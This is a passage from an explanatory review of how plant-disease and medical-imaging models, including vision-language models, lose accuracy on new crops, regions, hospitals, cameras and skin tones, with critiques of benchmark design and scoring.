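Accuracy on familiar photographs was also a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones. After five passes through the training data, the model scored 91.3% on the original source and 65.8% on the new regions. Two more passes raised accuracy by one point on the original source and by 17.5 points on the new regions. A developer who checked only the original source could have stopped training too early and released a model that was much less accurate on the new regions.

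This test changed the region, the cameras and the photographers together, so it cannot show how much of the loss is due to local varieties, the season or how the disease looks.

### New crops, and a score of 99.15%

SCOLD is a contrastive VLM for leaf diseases. Nguyen Quoc, Le Thi Thu and Quach (2025), in *A Vision-Language Foundation Model for Leaf Disease Identification*, trained it on LeafNet, which combines a dozen collections, including PlantVillage and PlantDoc. The 2026 paper introduced LeafBench, a set of 13,950 questions about some of LeafNet's images, and reported in its abstract that SCOLD identified diseases with 99.15% accuracy.

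In the paper's results, 99.15% is SCOLD's score for telling healthy leaves from diseased ones, and its score for naming the disease is 98.85%. More importantly, SCOLD had already trained on LeafNet, the source of the LeafBench images, so it may have seen some of the test photographs. For this test, the researchers also fine-tuned it on 60% of LeafBench and scored it on the other 40%. CLIP, which lacked SCOLD's earlier training on leaves, reached 96.20% on disease names after fine-tuning on LeafBench, so most of SCOLD's score doesn't depend on that earlier training.

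The paper also compares SCOLD with image-only models, but the image-only models' scores in the "healthy or diseased" and "disease" columns are identical to their accuracy and F1 scores in an earlier test with 97 classes. These scores therefore don't show how the image-only models would do on the LeafBench questions.

Without the extra fine-tuning, SCOLD still identified 95.85% of the diseases in LeafBench. The 2025 paper shows much better how SCOLD handles unfamiliar material, because it tested the model on ten collections outside LeafNet. Nine cover crops that LeafNet lacks, and the tenth covers chilli, which LeafNet includes. In the table, "guessing" is the expected score for choosing at random among a collection's classes.

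| Crop | Guessing (%) | SCOLD, no examples (%) | SCOLD, one labelled image per class (%) | SCOLD, 16 per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guava | 20 | 59.24 | 66.62 | 84.22 |
| Spinach | 20 | 48.39 | 48.32 | 60.81 |
| Durian | 25 | 46.97 | 78.93 | 97.09 |
| Wheat | 33 | 42.26 | 67.32 | 86.73 |
| Eggplant | 17 | 36.64 | 46.09 | 54.55 |
| Black gram | 20 | 32.01 | 59.51 | 97.22 |
| Radish | 20 | 25.73 | 55.22 | 95.82 |
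| Onion | 25 | 20.39 | 43.38 | 62.58 |
| Chilli | 20 | 17.22 | 49.91 | 69.98 |
| Soursop | 17 | 17.11 | 82.64 | 98.61 |
| Average | 22 | 35 | 60 | 81 |

Without examples, SCOLD averaged about 35%, only one point above SigLIP2, a general contrastive VLM. Training on 186,000 leaf photographs gave SCOLD almost no advantage on new crops. It did worse than guessing on onions and on chilli, the only tested crop it had trained on.

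In the soursop row, a single labelled image of each condition raised SCOLD's accuracy from 17% to 83%. This suggests that its visual encoder could already largely separate the diseases, but the model hadn't learned which name belonged to which appearance. However, the examples came from the same collection as the test images, so they may also have taught it about the background or the camera. ResNet50V2, an ordinary CNN, averaged about 78% with 16 images per class, close to SCOLD's 81%.

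#### How the crop gives away the disease

Part of the gap between 96% and 35% probably comes from the answer options. One sample question in LeafBench shows an apple leaf and offers apple black rot, apple scab, rice brown spot and tea red leaf. Anyone who recognizes an apple leaf can rule out two options without examining the lesion, and then has an even chance of guessing right. In the ten other collections, every option belongs to the same crop, so recognizing the crop doesn't rule any out.

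General models' scores on LeafBench fit this explanation. The table shows results on the full set without fine-tuning.

| Model | Crop (%) | Disease (%) | Main symptom (%) | Type of pathogen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.58 | 85.27 | 51.64 | 56.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.21 | 78.54 | 48.99 | 51.23 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.82 | 33.64 | 32.09 | 70.82 |
| Guessing | 26.20 | 24.07 | 26.18 | 26.14 |

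GPT-4o chose the right disease 85% of the time, but the right symptom only 52% of the time and the right type of pathogen only 56% of the time. Anyone who has truly identified apple black rot also knows that a fungus causes it, so many of GPT-4o's correct disease names probably came from recognizing the crop.

LLaVA-NeXT's score of 70.82% on pathogens is no better evidence of skill. Fungi cause 43 of the 62 diseases in LeafNet, or 69%, so a model could get a similar score by answering "fungal" nearly every time.

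### Rare diseases and close look-alikes

AgroBench, the test by Shinoda and colleagues, makes the crop much less useful as a clue. Its 1,502 disease questions cover 682 combinations of crop and disease. The four wrong answers to each question are diseases that cause similar symptoms or commonly affect the same plant. GPT-4o scored 64.18%, 21 points below its LeafBench result, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.92%. Guessing would give 21.77%. Harder options are only part of the reason for GPT-4o's lower score, because the diseases in AgroBench are also far more varied.

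AgroBench covers so many combinations that it has only about two questions for each, too few to measure how well a model recognizes any particular disease. Its overall score also mixes rare diseases with common ones. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Shinoda and colleagues asked 28 students with at least a bachelor's degree in agriculture to answer a sample of the questions without using the internet. They scored 25% on disease identification, barely above guessing. GPT-4o therefore did far better than people with general training who had to cover 160 crops from memory. An agronomist who sees the same few crops every week would be a more demanding comparison.

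The annotator had removed unclear photographs from AgroBench, so poor image quality cannot explain many of GPT-4o's mistakes on it. Shinoda and colleagues examined up to 15 of these errors in each of seven kinds of task, which included questions on weeds and farm machinery as well as diseases. They attributed 52% of the errors to missing knowledge and 33% to misreading the image. In one case the correct answer was Sclerotinia blight, a fungal disease. GPT-4o ruled it out because it saw no white, cottony growth on the stem, without considering that the disease also causes wilting and discoloration. It chose a disease that more often affects the roots.

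### What a model does with a disease it never learned

A classifier with a fixed list has to choose something from that list. Its percentages can look convincing even when nothing fits, because the softmax formula uses only the differences between the scores. Suppose that a familiar leaf gets scores of 12, 10 and 9 for three diseases, and a leaf with an unknown disease gets 2, 0 and −1. The second set of scores is much lower, which could be a sign that none of the three diseases is present. But softmax turns both sets into the same percentages:

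$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+e^{10}+e^{9}} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}+e^{-1}} \approx 84\%$$

A contrastive VLM has the same limitation within any one list of disease names, but the user can add a new name at any time. SCOLD's results on onion and soursop show that this may help little when the model has not learned during training to link the name to the disease's appearance.

A generative VLM can name any disease it has learned from text, even one that rarely or never appeared in its training images. It can also describe the symptoms without naming a disease, or state that it cannot identify the cause. But it may instead name a more familiar disease. In an example from Jena and Arjunan, a banana plant had Moko, a bacterial wilt. Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed it as most likely yellow Sigatoka, a fungal leaf spot, and GPT-5.3 attributed the damage to drying, ageing or the environment. A farmer who followed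 either answer might leave the plant standing, although the recommended response to Moko is to remove infected plants and disinfect the tools.

The training text for both models very probably included the word "Moko", so this may be a failure to connect the name with a picture rather than a gap in vocabulary. A single case can't show how often this happens.

### Twenty-seven datasets, with and without options

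Ranario and Earles (2025), in *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, compared VLMs on a wider range of material, using 27 public datasets with 248,000 images and 162 classes that covered crop diseases, pests and other damage, and plant and weed species. They held out 30% of each dataset for testing and, to save money, ran some models on only a sample of those test images.

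Each model answered in two formats. It picked one category from a list drawn from several species, and it answered an open question in a sentence. For diseases and pests, the open question named the crop.

| Model | With options (%) | Open question, judged by a language model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 62 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | – | 25 |
| Qwen-VL-72B | 42 | 22 |

Providing answer options roughly doubled the scores of the two models with results both with and without them. With options, a model doesn't have to recall a disease's name or choose between several names for the same disease, and every disease not on the list is ruled out. Across the models, pests and damage were the hardest category, and plant and weed species were the easiest. Gemini-3 Pro reached 74% on species with options.

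Ranario and Earles suggest that a farming service should give the model a short list of diseases that suit the crop, the region and the stage of growth. This is sensible as long as the list includes the right answer. If a disease is missing from the list because it has just arrived in the region, the model will misdiagnose it unless it can reject every option.

#### "None of the above"

To test whether models can reject all the other options, Ranario and Earles added "None of the above" to the questions on diseases, pests and damage. It was the correct answer 30% of the time. They tested two open models, Qwen-VL-7B and Qwen-VL-72B, on three kinds of question. The options came from several species, from one species, or from one species with the crop named in the question.

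The best results were 42% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. These totals hide the ability that the test should measure. If *a* is the accuracy when the right disease is listed and *b* the accuracy when it is not, then

$$\text{total} = 0.7a + 0.3b$$

A model that never answers "none" but gets 64% of the questions with a listed answer right would score 45% overall. So would a model that always recognizes when the answer is missing but gets only 21% of the other questions right. A model that answered "none" to everything would score 30%. A service needs separate accuracy figures for the two kinds of question, because a model that never answers "none" would give every farmer with an unlisted disease a wrong diagnosis.

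Ranario and Earles conclude that options from other species inflate accuracy. Their reasoning is sound, as the apple question in LeafBench shows, but their own result suggests the opposite, because both models did best when all the options came from one species and the question named the crop. If options from other species had made the test easier, both models should have scored highest on the mixed list. Naming the crop may have helped enough to hide the effect, and the lists may also have differed in length. A fairer test would use lists of equal length and name the crop either in every question or in none.

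"None of the above" is also an imperfect test of how a model handles unknown diseases. A model that reliably identifies early blight can answer "none" when early blight isn't on the list. This is easier than recognizing that a leaf has a disease the model was never trained on.

#### The comparison with a trained classifier

All the VLMs scored well below YOLO11, an image-only model that Ranario and Earles fine-tuned for the task. Ranario and Earles conclude that VLMs are not ready to replace such models.

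YOLO11 had a large advantage in the comparison because it was trained on the same datasets that supplied the test images. Its training data had the same label names and crops, and probably the same backgrounds and cameras. The VLMs received no examples from the task. Ranario and Earles do not describe how they chose YOLO11's training images, so readers can't check how closely they resembled the test images.

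The result shows that where labelled photographs from the place of use already exist, a small model trained on them is likely to beat a chatbot that wasn't. It doesn't show which would do better on a farm that is new to both. On the potato photographs, for example, zero-shot CLIP beat the CNNs that had been trained on PlantVillage. Researchers could find out by training YOLO11 on 26 of the datasets and testing it on the diseases they share with the 27th.

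### How the scoring changes the result

Ranario and Earles first scored open answers with a program that compared each reply's wording with the correct label. It accepted replies that matched the label exactly, contained it, or were at least 60% similar to it. GPT-5 scored highest by this measure, at 21%. They then had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether the reply and the label meant the same thing, and counted only the matches it made with high confidence. Gemini-3 Pro scored highest by this second measure, at 30%.

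Both methods can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. One of the program's measures is the share of the label's words that appear in the reply. If the label is "bacterial leaf spot" and the model answers "Septoria leaf spot", two of the three words match. This 67% match is enough to count as correct, although the first disease is bacterial and the second is fungal. The program would reject a correct answer that used the disease's scientific name.

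The language model can recognize such synonyms, but it was instructed to consider whether the two labels were "synonyms or related terms", and related terms can refer to different diseases. Ranario and Earles acknowledge that the model may get fine distinctions wrong. They recommend publishing both scores along with samples of the judgements.

Longer answers create a different problem, because a model's rank can depend on how its answers are scored. *PlantExpertVQA* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on a new set of 765,186 questions and answers about plant photographs. Qwen2-VL-2B, which gave short answers, had the highest exact-match score, at 8.91%. Gemma-3-4B wrote longer answers and scored only 2.04% on exact matches, but it came first on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

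Neither exact match nor ROUGE-L is a good test of diagnosis. For example, one reference answer is "The large, dark, water-soaked lesions are a key sign of Late Blight." A model that correctly answered "late blight" would fail the exact match and get less than 30% on ROUGE-L, while a model that copied the sentence but wrote "early blight" would get over 90% on ROUGE-L.

Fine-tuning can look more effective than it is. Sakib and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 500 images, and its ROUGE-L score reached 61.70%, compared with 15.26% for the best model without fine-tuning. Their dataset contains 203 combinations of crop and condition, so the model saw an average of fewer than three images for each. Much of the improvement probably came from learning how the reference answers were phrased.

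#### Newer models on the banana photographs

Jena and Arjunan also tested newer models on photographs from the new regions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview identified 23.90% of the diseases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 13.85%, compared with 83.28% for BananaVLM. Both Gemini models are lighter models, so the results don't show what the strongest recent ones can do.

The models received no list of diseases, and a reply counted as correct only if it contained the exact label. One label, "Yellow & Black Sigatoka", covers 35% of the diseased photographs in the original test set. A model that answered "black Sigatoka" would get no credit. BananaVLM had learned the exact labels during training.

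The rule was lenient in other cases. An answer of "Black Sigatoka" would count as correct for the separate class "Sigatoka" because it contains that word. That class made up another 17% of those photographs but is absent from the collection from the new regions. This may explain much of why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.42% on the original source but 20.09% on the new regions, even though Jena and Arjunan had not trained it on either.

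The Gemini models also told diseased plants from healthy ones in 90–94% of the photographs from the original source. But 88% of those photographs showed diseased plants, so a program that always answered "diseased" would have done nearly as well.

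## Medical photographs from patients and ordinary clinics

Many public collections of skin photographs show a single lesion, in focus and evenly lit. When a hospital doctor asks a dermatologist about a rash, the pictures usually come from a phone or an ordinary camera. They may show several lesions along with bedding or clothes, and the doctor's accompanying note may be wrong. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well generative VLMs perform on such photographs and notes.

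### Consultation photographs from a hospital

The study used 46,405 photographs from 5,811 cases seen by an inpatient dermatology service at Yale between 2014 and 2023. Five models each gave three possible diagnoses as free text. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is one of the three. A language model graded a sample of 2,000 from each collection, and its grades agreed well with those of dermatologists who checked some of them.

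| Model | DermNet (%) | Fitzpatrick17k (%) | SCIN (%) | Hospital, photographs only (%) | Hospital, photographs and referrer's note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25 | 32.35 | 48.60 | 24.65 | 38.93 |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.55 | 20.00 | 39.50 | 13.35 | 28.75 |

GPT-4.1 was the only commercial model. MedGemma was the best of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The weakest of the four scored 1.50% on hospital photographs alone.

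In their summary, Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 did 17.6 percentage points worse on the hospital pictures than on DermNet. The gap is 7.7 points for Fitzpatrick17k and 24 for SCIN. Both models did best on SCIN, which consists of photographs that people took of their own skin, so untrained photographers and household lighting can't be the whole reason for the poor hospital results. The hospital pictures were probably not unusually bad, since dermatology staff took some of them, and Jiang and colleagues expect worse quality in referrals from primary care and emergency departments.

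#### What the referrer's note adds

Some notes only described the patient, while others suggested a diagnosis. The table gives top-3 accuracy before and after the models received each kind of note.

| Model | Descriptive note: before → after (%) | Note suggesting a diagnosis: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.54 → 32.24 | 23.11 → 46.61 |
| MedGemma-4B | 12.94 → 22.43 | 14.24 → 37.07 |
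| LLaVA-Med | 3.66 → 18.97 | 4.46 → 36.85 |

A model can score higher when given a suggested diagnosis just by repeating it. This probably accounts for much of LLaVA-Med's rise from 4% to 37%, since the version that Lotfinia and colleagues tested on chest X-rays gave the same answer whatever the image showed. Testing the model with the notes but no photographs would show how much the photographs added.

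Notes also made some correct answers wrong. Out of every 100 cases with descriptive notes, GPT-4.1 got about 24 right from the photographs alone. With the notes, it lost 8 of those and gained 16 others, for a total of 32. The paper's "degradation rate" is the share of initially correct answers that were lost, here about a third. For SkinGPT-4 it was 84%, or roughly 16 answers out of 19. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the proportion of cases that got worse, but it covers only the cases SkinGPT-4 got right from the photographs, which were fewer than 2% of the total.

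Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at picking out visual features and less at reasoning. Dermatologists rated the replies from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy and for how precisely they described features relevant to the diagnosis. On hospital photographs without notes, MedGemma's correct replies averaged 4.25 for precise description, and its wrong ones averaged 1.23. Factual accuracy differed much less, at 4.50 for correct replies and 3.36 for wrong ones. LLaVA-Med averaged 4.00 for factual accuracy whether its diagnosis was right or wrong, so a doctor could not have spotted its errors by looking for false medical statements.

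These ratings are fairly weak evidence about what caused the errors. The percentages are consistent with only about 30 replies per model in each setting. Also, a reply that names the wrong disease will tend to describe features that have little to do with the right one, whichever step went wrong first.

#### Finding the urgent cases

A model that can't name a disease might still recognize that a patient needs to be seen quickly. Jiang and colleagues drew up a list of severe diagnoses and measured the models' sensitivity to them. From hospital photographs alone, MedGemma reached 45.6% and GPT-4.1 36.4%. With notes added, both reached roughly 55–65%, and LLaVA-Med reached about 65–72%. Sensitivity generally fell when the researchers removed the cases in which the note suggested a diagnosis.

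Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases, or 440 in every 1,000. Of those 440, GPT-4.1 would miss about 280 from photographs alone, and LLaVA-Med would miss more than 120 even with notes. LLaVA-Med's lead means little without its specificity, since a model that called every rash severe would miss no severe cases. Jiang and colleagues see triage as a more realistic use than diagnosis, but only with human oversight.

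### Patient photographs and three dermatologists

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three low- to mid-priced commercial VLMs with individual dermatologists on cases from SCIN, whose organizers recruited contributors through web-search advertisements in 2023. Up to three dermatologists had reviewed each case, each listing up to three diagnoses in order of confidence.

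The reference labels are dermatologists' opinions, so the study measures agreement with dermatologists. For each case, Dolphin and Knowles set one dermatologist aside and used the other two as the reference. They scored the held-out dermatologist and the model against that reference, allowing both the same number of diagnoses. Repeating this for each of the three dermatologists in 78 cases gave 234 comparisons. The models saw only the photographs.

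| What counts as agreement | Held-out dermatologist (%) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis matches one from either colleague | 74.4 | 68.4 | 56.8 | 55.1 |
| First diagnosis matches one from either colleague | 58.1 | 55.1 | 43.2 | 34.2 |
| Any diagnosis matches one that both colleagues listed | 30.8 | 30.8 | 24.8 | 19.2 |
| First diagnosis matches the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6 | 29.1 | 21.8 | 17.1 |

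Dolphin and Knowles call the best model essentially equal to an individual dermatologist on the two strictest measures. On the last one, Gemini leads by one comparison out of 234. With only 78 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Gemini could easily be somewhat worse or somewhat better than a dermatologist. The third measure also hides differences, because if the two colleagues listed no diagnosis in common, neither the doctor nor the model can score, however good their answers are.

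The sample leaves out most of the difficult photographs. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 of the public cases. Dolphin and Knowles kept the 318 whose photographs all three judged good enough to grade and excluded the other 398. The public files combine the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list. The researchers could match each diagnosis to a dermatologist in 78 of the 318 cases, and in these the dermatologists tended to be less certain. The study therefore covers hard cases in acceptable photographs. The prompt also told each model to judge image quality, but that is a separate ability from diagnosis.

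Dermatologists usually record skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very fair) to VI (very dark). Of the 78 contributors, 18 (about 23%) reported type V or VI. Dolphin and Knowles do not report accuracy by skin type, and a figure based on 18 people would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

#### Turning free text into fixed labels

SCIN sorts skin conditions into 370 categories. The dermatologists' diagnoses already used these categories, but the models answered in free text. A program assigned each answer to a category using a list of synonyms, exact and approximate text matching, and a search for category names inside longer phrases. Answers it could not assign counted as wrong.

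Approximate matching assigned categories to all the answers from Gemini and GPT-4o-mini but only 89.4% of those from Claude, which tended to use more specific names. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered Claude's score by about five points on the strictest measure. Adding those points back would give Claude about 27%, close to both Gemini and the dermatologists. The matching may also have put some answers in the wrong category, which is a risk in the crop tests too.

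Some of the categories are narrow. Ringworm of the body, the groin and the feet are three separate labels, so a model that recognizes a fungal infection but picks the wrong one of the three gets no credit on the stricter measures. A doctor would consider that answer nearly right, and the treatment is often similar.

When the models also received details such as the patient's age, symptoms and affected body part, Claude improved on all four measures, by up to 7.3 points, and Gemini got worse on all four, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. In the hospital evaluation, every model improved when given the referrer's note. This difference may be because a doctor's note often contains a professional judgement, which a patient's answers to a form do not. With 78 cases, changes of a few points may also be due to chance.

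### How a different mix of conditions lowers accuracy

A model's accuracy can fall in a new clinic even if it recognizes every condition exactly as well as before. As with image faults, overall accuracy depends on how common each condition is. In this invented example, only the shares differ:

| Condition | Accuracy in both places (%) | Share in a family practice (%) | Share in a hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
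| Eczema | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Fungal infection | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Drug eruption | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **80** | **60** |

The model loses 20 points although no photograph is worse. Part of the drop in the banana study arose in the same way.

This matters for the Yale results because only about 19% of the cases in the public collections were severe, compared with 44% in the hospital. That difference alone can't explain how much lower GPT-4.1 scored in the hospital than on DermNet. Even if it had failed on every severe DermNet case, it would have been right on about 52% of the others, and the hospital's share of severe cases would then lower its score to 29%, still above the 24.65% it actually got. MedGemma was about as accurate on severe cases as on the rest, yet its score halved. But the mix of diseases within the severe and non-severe groups also changed. The hospital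 had many drug eruptions, for example, and Jiang and colleagues name both the complexity of the cases and the photography as causes of the gap.

#### Clinic and patient photographs at Stanford

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, could examine the mix of conditions separately from who took the photographs. They tested a specialist classifier from Google on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, where staff had taken the photographs in some cases and patients in others. The classifier ranks 419 skin conditions and does not write text, but its visual encoder was trained on captioned web images, much as CLIP's was. The classifier also uses answers to 25 questions about the patient.

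A panel of three dermatologists supplied the reference diagnoses, and the researchers compared the classifier with the Stanford dermatologists who had handled the cases. They then resampled the cases so that the mix of conditions matched that in the classifier's development data. The figures are top-3 accuracies.

| Mix of conditions | Classifier, clinic photographs (%) | Classifier, patient photographs (%) | Dermatologists, clinic photographs (%) | Dermatologists, patient photographs (%) |
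|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at Stanford | 73.6 | 70.7 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| As in the development data | 83.6 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 88.9 |

The classifier scored 82.6% on test cases from its original sources. Matching the mix therefore eliminated the gap for clinic photographs and about 70% of it for patient photographs.

The same calculation in the other direction gives a smaller effect. When the researchers resampled the original test cases to match Stanford's mix of conditions, accuracy fell 3.7 points, from 82.6% to 78.9%, which is 30–40% of the gap. The two results can differ because the first uses the classifier's accuracy on each condition at Stanford, and the second uses its accuracy on the original cases. The mix of conditions clearly matters, but it could account for anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the loss.

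Another result points to the mix of conditions. When Rikhye and colleagues adjusted the classifier's scores to the mix expected at Stanford, without retraining it on new images, accuracy rose by about 4 points on clinic photographs and 8 on patient photographs.

### How much of the loss comes from image quality

Rikhye and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the classifier's accuracy on clinic and patient photographs, but the dermatologists did better on patient photographs, which suggests that those cases were easier. When all three panel members agreed on the diagnosis, the classifier scored 82% on clinic photographs and 72% on patient photographs, while the Stanford dermatologists scored 92% and 95%. The classifier may therefore lose accuracy on patient photographs in a way that its overall scores don't show.

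The researchers then related errors to image quality, the type of condition, the patient's age and several other factors at once. Of the quality problems, only large areas of clothing or background had a statistically significant link to the classifier's errors. Such areas leave fewer pixels for the skin, and a model may also mistake something in them for a symptom. Blur and poor light may still cause errors, because the study had already dropped the few cases that the panel considered undiagnosable, some because of poor images. But the result suggests that in photographs a dermatologist can still read, ordinary image faults are a smaller problem than unexpected skin conditions.

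#### Clarity in retinal screening

Image quality is easier to study in retinal photographs because graders can score each one for clarity. In *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) screened people with type 2 diabetes at health centres in a rural Chinese county. They were screened for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the small blood vessels of the retina and can lead to blindness. EVisionAI, a specialist system that is not a VLM, examined two photographs of each eye. One was centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

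Across 3,392 eyes, the system had a sensitivity of 90.61% and a specificity of 98.99%. Mild and moderate loss of clarity did not affect its performance. Sensitivity fell to 80.95% in images with the least clear optic discs and to 87.50% in those with the least clear maculas. Specificity hardly changed, so poor images led mainly to missed disease rather than false alarms.

The definition of the clarity grades largely explains this threshold. Human graders could assess every lesion in grades 0 to 2, but at least one lesion was unreadable in grade 3. Faults had little effect on the system's accuracy when people could still read the lesions. Accuracy fell when the image no longer showed the evidence needed for diagnosis, as it did with blurred leaves.

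The next table shows how many diseased eyes the system detected at each stage. The clarity grades in the table are averages over the two photographs. In a tessellated retina, the blood vessels of the layer behind it show through as a striped pattern. This pattern is part of the eye, so a better photograph won't remove it. It is more common in older people and in long eyeballs.

| Condition of the eye or photographs | Early-stage disease detected | Sight-threatening disease detected |
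|---|---|---|
| Clarity grades 0–2 | 256 of 326 (78.5%) | 153 of 154 (99.4%) |
| Clarity grade 3 | 50 of 65 (76.9%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) |
| No, mild or moderate tessellation | 289 of 362 (79.8%) | 180 of 184 (97.8%) |
| Severe tessellation | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |

Tessellation, a natural pattern of visible vessels in the background of the retina, reduced detection of early disease more than poor clarity did, though the table includes only 28 diseased eyes with severe tessellation. Early retinopathy appears as tiny dots of blood and bulges in the vessels, which are easy to lose against this pattern. Blur had more effect on the detection of advanced disease, but the system missed only three eyes with the worst clarity. Every eye in which it missed sight-threatening disease had severe degeneration of the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. The clouded gel hid bleeding, or the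 system mistook it for fatty deposits on the retina.

Xue and colleagues excluded 104 eyes, 3% of those photographed, because the pictures were too poor to grade. The sensitivity figures therefore don't cover the worst images, and a screening programme would need another way to examine those patients. The study also tested only one system, trained for this one task. Imam and colleagues tested VLMs on artificially degraded retinal photographs, but some of those models could not read the clean ones, so comparable figures for VLMs are lacking.

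### Moving a model to another hospital

Chest X-rays provide the best-documented case of a medical model that did worse at a new hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A model trained on both sources had an AUC (the ranking measure from the potato study) of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

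The reason was that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the training data and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the source of an X-ray was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A separate CNN identified the source correctly in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from details such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that did not use the X-rays and simply ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861, higher than the trained model's AUC in Indiana.

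They confirmed the effect by changing only how common pneumonia was. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on its own test set but not in Indiana.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore exaggerates how much skill the model lost on the way to Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested it within each training hospital, where the source gives nothing away, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its result in Indiana was no worse, although it rests on only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The models trained at one hospital give a better idea of the real loss:

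| Training hospital | Same hospital | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |

Moving between the NIH and Mount Sinai cost 0.055 to 0.085. The drops in Indiana were smaller than that and not statistically significant.

Later work has found similar losses within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to recognize COVID-19 on chest X-rays taken between February 2020 and February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on test images from that period and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended to January 2022. A hospital that tests a model only before introducing it may not notice that its performance has dropped a year later.

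Newer and larger models still perform unevenly across patient groups. According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, studies have repeatedly found that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Evaluations of foundation models, which learn from very large general datasets before any medical use, found that the gaps can be wider for people in two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women.

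### Changing the camera

Most studies that compare cameras also use different patients for each camera. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades*, largely avoided this problem by photographing the same group of 1,099 Korean volunteers with a studio camera, a tablet and the volunteers' own phones. Their model graded eight signs of ageing, such as wrinkles and enlarged pores, which are cosmetic features rather than disease.

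The model, trained only on studio photographs, matched the dermatologists' grade exactly on 51% of studio photographs and came within one grade on 93%. These figures averaged about 43% and 84% on tablet pictures, and about 41% and 81% on phone pictures. Accuracy fell most for wrinkles around the eyes, where only 63% of the phone results were within one grade.

A different mix of patients can hardly explain this drop. But the shooting conditions changed along with the camera, since the studio used a flash and fixed angles, while the volunteers took their phone pictures at arm's length. For a diagnostic service, measuring the combined effect is probably more informative than isolating the camera's, because patients who use their own phones also choose the light and the distance.

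### Skin tones

Inflammation that looks bright red on fair skin may look purple, brown or grey on dark skin, and it often stands out less. A model that learned mostly from fair skin may therefore miss it. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested models on a varied set of images with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that they found lower performance on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that fine-tuning on suitable examples reduced the gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for skin types I–III than for IV–VI, and that it was substantially lower in community and smartphone settings than in specialist ones.

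Results for VLMs are less consistent. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested the model on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. For melanoma, it had significantly lower sensitivity, specificity and accuracy on skin types III–VI than on types I and II.

Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no such decline in a newer model. They used 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, with images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that dermatologists use. One task was to decide whether a lesion was malignant:

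| Skin-tone group | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 63.0 | 78.9 | 51.9 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 83.3 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 39.6 | 68.2 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| 5 (lightest) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 63.6 |
| All | 55.9 | 56.5 | 55.2 |

GPT-5.2 did best on the two darkest groups, but its overall accuracy was only slightly better than a coin toss, and in group 4 it was worse than a coin toss. As with the VLMs that could not read clean medical images, equal results mean little when a model can barely do the task. On a second task, GPT-5.2's first three diagnoses included the correct one in 62–70% of cases, again with no steady decline towards darker skin. Frederickson and colleagues present their findings as evidence of relative fairness, not readiness for clinical use.

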